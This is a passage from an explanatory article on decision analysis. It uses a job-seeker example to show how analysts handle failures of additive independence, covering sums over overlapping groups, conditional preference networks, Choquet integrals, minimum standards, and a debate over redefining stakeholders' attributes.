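| 1 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The balanced job is better if the office days are ideal. If the office days are as bad as possible, the lowest score is 0 for both jobs, so balance between the other two attributes no longer matters. The mixture therefore suits someone whose trade-offs between two attributes change when a third is very bad. The answer to one more indifference question, between a lopsided job and a balanced one, gives the size of the 40% share.

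Analysts can also use different formulas at different levels. The fish ecologist's rule in the Swiss river study multiplied within groups and added across them, and the job seeker's rule similarly multiplies travel by office days and subtracts the result from salary. Analysts who aren't sure which combination to use can compare the candidates with the method from *Identifying non-additive multi-attribute value functions based on uncertain indifference statements*.

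### Sums over overlapping groups

In a sum over groups, each term is a score for a combination of attributes. The groups may share attributes, and the assumption that such a sum is valid goes by the name of generalised additive independence. Suppose the job seeker also dislikes a noisy office, and that noise matters more the more days they spend there. Their preferences might then follow

V = v1(salary) + v2(travel, office days) + v3(noise, office days)

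The number of office days affects how much people mind both travel and noise, but noise doesn't affect how much they mind travel, or vice versa. To test this, the analyst fixes the number of office days and checks that the extra salary needed to make up for another hour of travel is the same in a quiet office and a noisy one. The analyst then repeats the check for other numbers of days, where the extra salary may be different but still shouldn't depend on the noise.

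Suppose each of the four attributes has five levels. An additive model needs 20 scores, one for each level. The formula above needs 5 + 25 + 25, or 55. Putting travel, noise and office days into a single group would take 5 + 125, or 130, and scoring every possible job would take 625. Reducing the number of scores this way requires knowing which attributes interact, and finding that out takes more tests. The scores are also harder to interpret. The analyst can add any amount that depends only on the number of office days to v2 and subtract it from v3 without changing any total, so a score for travel and office days has no meaning by itself.

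### Preferences without numbers

A conditional preference network can represent the preferences of a gourmet who wants red wine with beef and white with fish. It is a diagram with an arrow from one attribute to another whenever the best level of the second depends on the level of the first, plus a table that ranks the levels in each case. To build it, the analyst only needs to ask for choices between alternatives that differ in one attribute.

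For someone who likes the office but hates long journeys, an arrow would run from travel to office days. The tables would state that one hour is better than two, that five days are better than one with a one-hour journey, and that one day is better than five with a two-hour journey. At a fixed salary, these statements rank the four possible jobs from best to worst:

1. one hour, five days
2. one hour, one day
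3. two hours, one day
4. two hours, five days

The network doesn't measure trade-offs, so it can't rank job A against job B when one has the higher salary and the other the shorter journey. It can eliminate some options, but choosing among the rest often requires another question. It also doesn't help with the person who counts weekly hours, because their preferred level of each attribute never changes.

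### Weights for groups

The Choquet integral, one of the fuzzy integrals mentioned earlier, gives a weight to every group of attributes as well as to each attribute. Suppose salary and the journey each have a weight of 0.3 alone and 1 together. A job scores 0.8 on salary and 0.5 on the journey. Both attributes reach 0.5, so this shared part is multiplied by the joint weight of 1, which gives 0.5. Salary exceeds it by 0.3, and this excess is multiplied by salary's own weight of 0.3, which gives 0.09. The total is 0.59.

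A job that scores 1 and 0 gets 0.3 under this rule, while one that scores 0.5 on both attributes gets 0.5. If each attribute alone had a weight of 0.7, the first job would get 0.7, which suits someone who accepts one good attribute in place of another. With three or more attributes, the trade-off between two of them can also depend on whether a third scores higher or lower than they do, so the formula can represent some failures of preferential independence.

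Like the minimum rule, it requires scores that are comparable across attributes, because the calculation starts by sorting them. The number of weights is another obstacle. The table shows how many independent constants each formula needs in addition to the scores.

| Formula | Three attributes | Ten attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 9 |
| Multiplicative formula | 3 | 10 |
| Mixture of minimum and weighted sum | 3 | 10 |
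| Choquet integral, interactions in pairs only | 5 | 54 |
| Choquet integral, all groups | 6 | 1,022 |

Setting each constant by questioning requires at least one answer, and several if the analyst wants to average out errors. With ten attributes, the full Choquet integral would need at least 1,022 answers. Nobody will answer that many questions, so the method is practical only if the analyst assumes most of the weights or estimates them from other data. A formula with many constants also fits careless answers closely, and its results are harder to explain to the people they affect. The engineer in the river study chose to add scores partly for that reason.

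### Minimum standards before scoring

If a parent refuses any journey over 100 minutes, whatever the salary, the analyst should set a limit rather than change the formula. The analyst removes every job beyond the limit and adds up the scores of the rest. This takes few extra questions, because the analyst has already asked most of what is needed to find the limit.

The journey scale now ends at 100 minutes, so the analyst has to ask again for the weight of travel. If someone has several limits, there may be no job that meets them all. The analyst then has to ask which limit they would relax first. If they can name one, at least one of the limits was open to compensation after all.

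If the person refuses every trade between two attributes, however small the loss, a score that lets one attribute compensate for the other cannot represent their preferences. The analyst can instead rank the options lexicographically. This is the simplest model, but under it a tiny advantage on the more important attribute outweighs a large gain on the other, so the analyst should show the person an example of this before using the model.

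### Should stakeholders' objectives change to suit the formula?

Redefining attributes assumes that the analyst is free to do so. Reichert and colleagues point out that in an applied decision, the stakeholders decide which sub-objectives and attributes describe the system, and the analyst's task is to find the value function that best fits the stakeholders' expressed preferences. They acknowledge that adding scores is simple, needs the fewest questions and has ready-made software, and that a good choice of sub-objectives and attributes can strengthen independence. They think these advantages may explain why the large majority of applications add scores, despite an extensive literature on other ways to combine them.

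In their own study, in which officials and consultants described an ideal lake shore, the functions were strongly non-additive and partly non-concave. With a concave function, the midpoint between two states never scores below the average of their scores. A weighted sum and the minimum rule are concave. A rule that takes the best score is not, because two states that score (1, 0) and (0, 1) would each get 1, while their midpoint (0.5, 0.5) would get only 0.5. Many of the standard alternatives to the sum reward balance, and an analyst who considered only those could miss non-concave preferences.

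Fischer takes almost the opposite position. He quotes the decision theorist Ward Edwards, who found it hard to imagine circumstances in which the assumptions behind adding fail. Fischer thought this was generally right for choices without risk, if the attributes are well defined. The argument holds in the job example, where replacing the two attributes with weekly hours of travel makes the sum valid and describes the person's concern better.

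The disagreement depends on whether the stakeholders recognise the new attribute as what they meant. Most people would accept pairs of shoes in place of left and right shoes. But if somebody lists several features of a natural shore because a good shore needs all of them together, no count or total of those features expresses the same objective. An analyst who insists on a count or total replaces the stakeholders' objective with one that is easier to calculate. The new attribute may also require measurements that nobody has taken.

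The lake shore example doesn't show how often this happens in choices among jobs or houses, where people often accept that a higher salary or a lower price makes up for a drawback. Some strongly non-additive functions also become sums once the analyst rescales the scores. I think the analyst should first propose better attributes and ask the stakeholders whether anything they care about is missing. If they object, the analyst should keep their list and change the formula. Reichert and colleagues don't recommend abandoning the sum in general. They want analysts to test it during the interviews, and note that a successful test increases confidence in an additive model.

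### From the failure to the response

1. Ask the failed question again in the same form, together with one that the person passed. If the failure disappears, treat it as an error in the answers.
2. Work out whether the dependence is large enough to change the best option, and ask the person to choose between the top two. If it can't change the choice, keep the sum and record the range of levels for which this holds.
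3. Otherwise, use the table. Try the response in the middle column first.

| What the answers show | First response | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The best level of one attribute depends on another | Merge the two attributes | Score their combinations, or use a conditional preference network to eliminate options |
| The trade-off between two attributes depends on a third | Merge attributes, remove a duplicate, add a missing attribute or narrow a range | A sum over groups, a mixed rule or a Choquet integral |
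| There are only two attributes, and the Thomsen condition fails | Narrow the ranges | Score their combinations |
| The person prefers balanced options, but every pair passes | Obtain the scores from trade-offs | The multiplicative formula |
| The person prefers one of two coin tosses with the same odds for each attribute | The multiplicative formula, if one attribute passes the test for utility independence | A utility function with more interaction constants |
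| No gain makes up for a level below some limit | A minimum standard, then a weighted sum | A limit that depends on another attribute |
| No gain makes up for any loss | Sort by the most important attribute | The minimum rule, if the person looks at the worst score |

4. Test the new model with hypothetical alternatives that the analyst didn't use to build it. For the job seeker, this could mean predicting the choice between a job at €55,000 with eight weekly hours and one at €51,000 with four, then asking. The model gives €45,400 and €46,200, so it predicts the second job.
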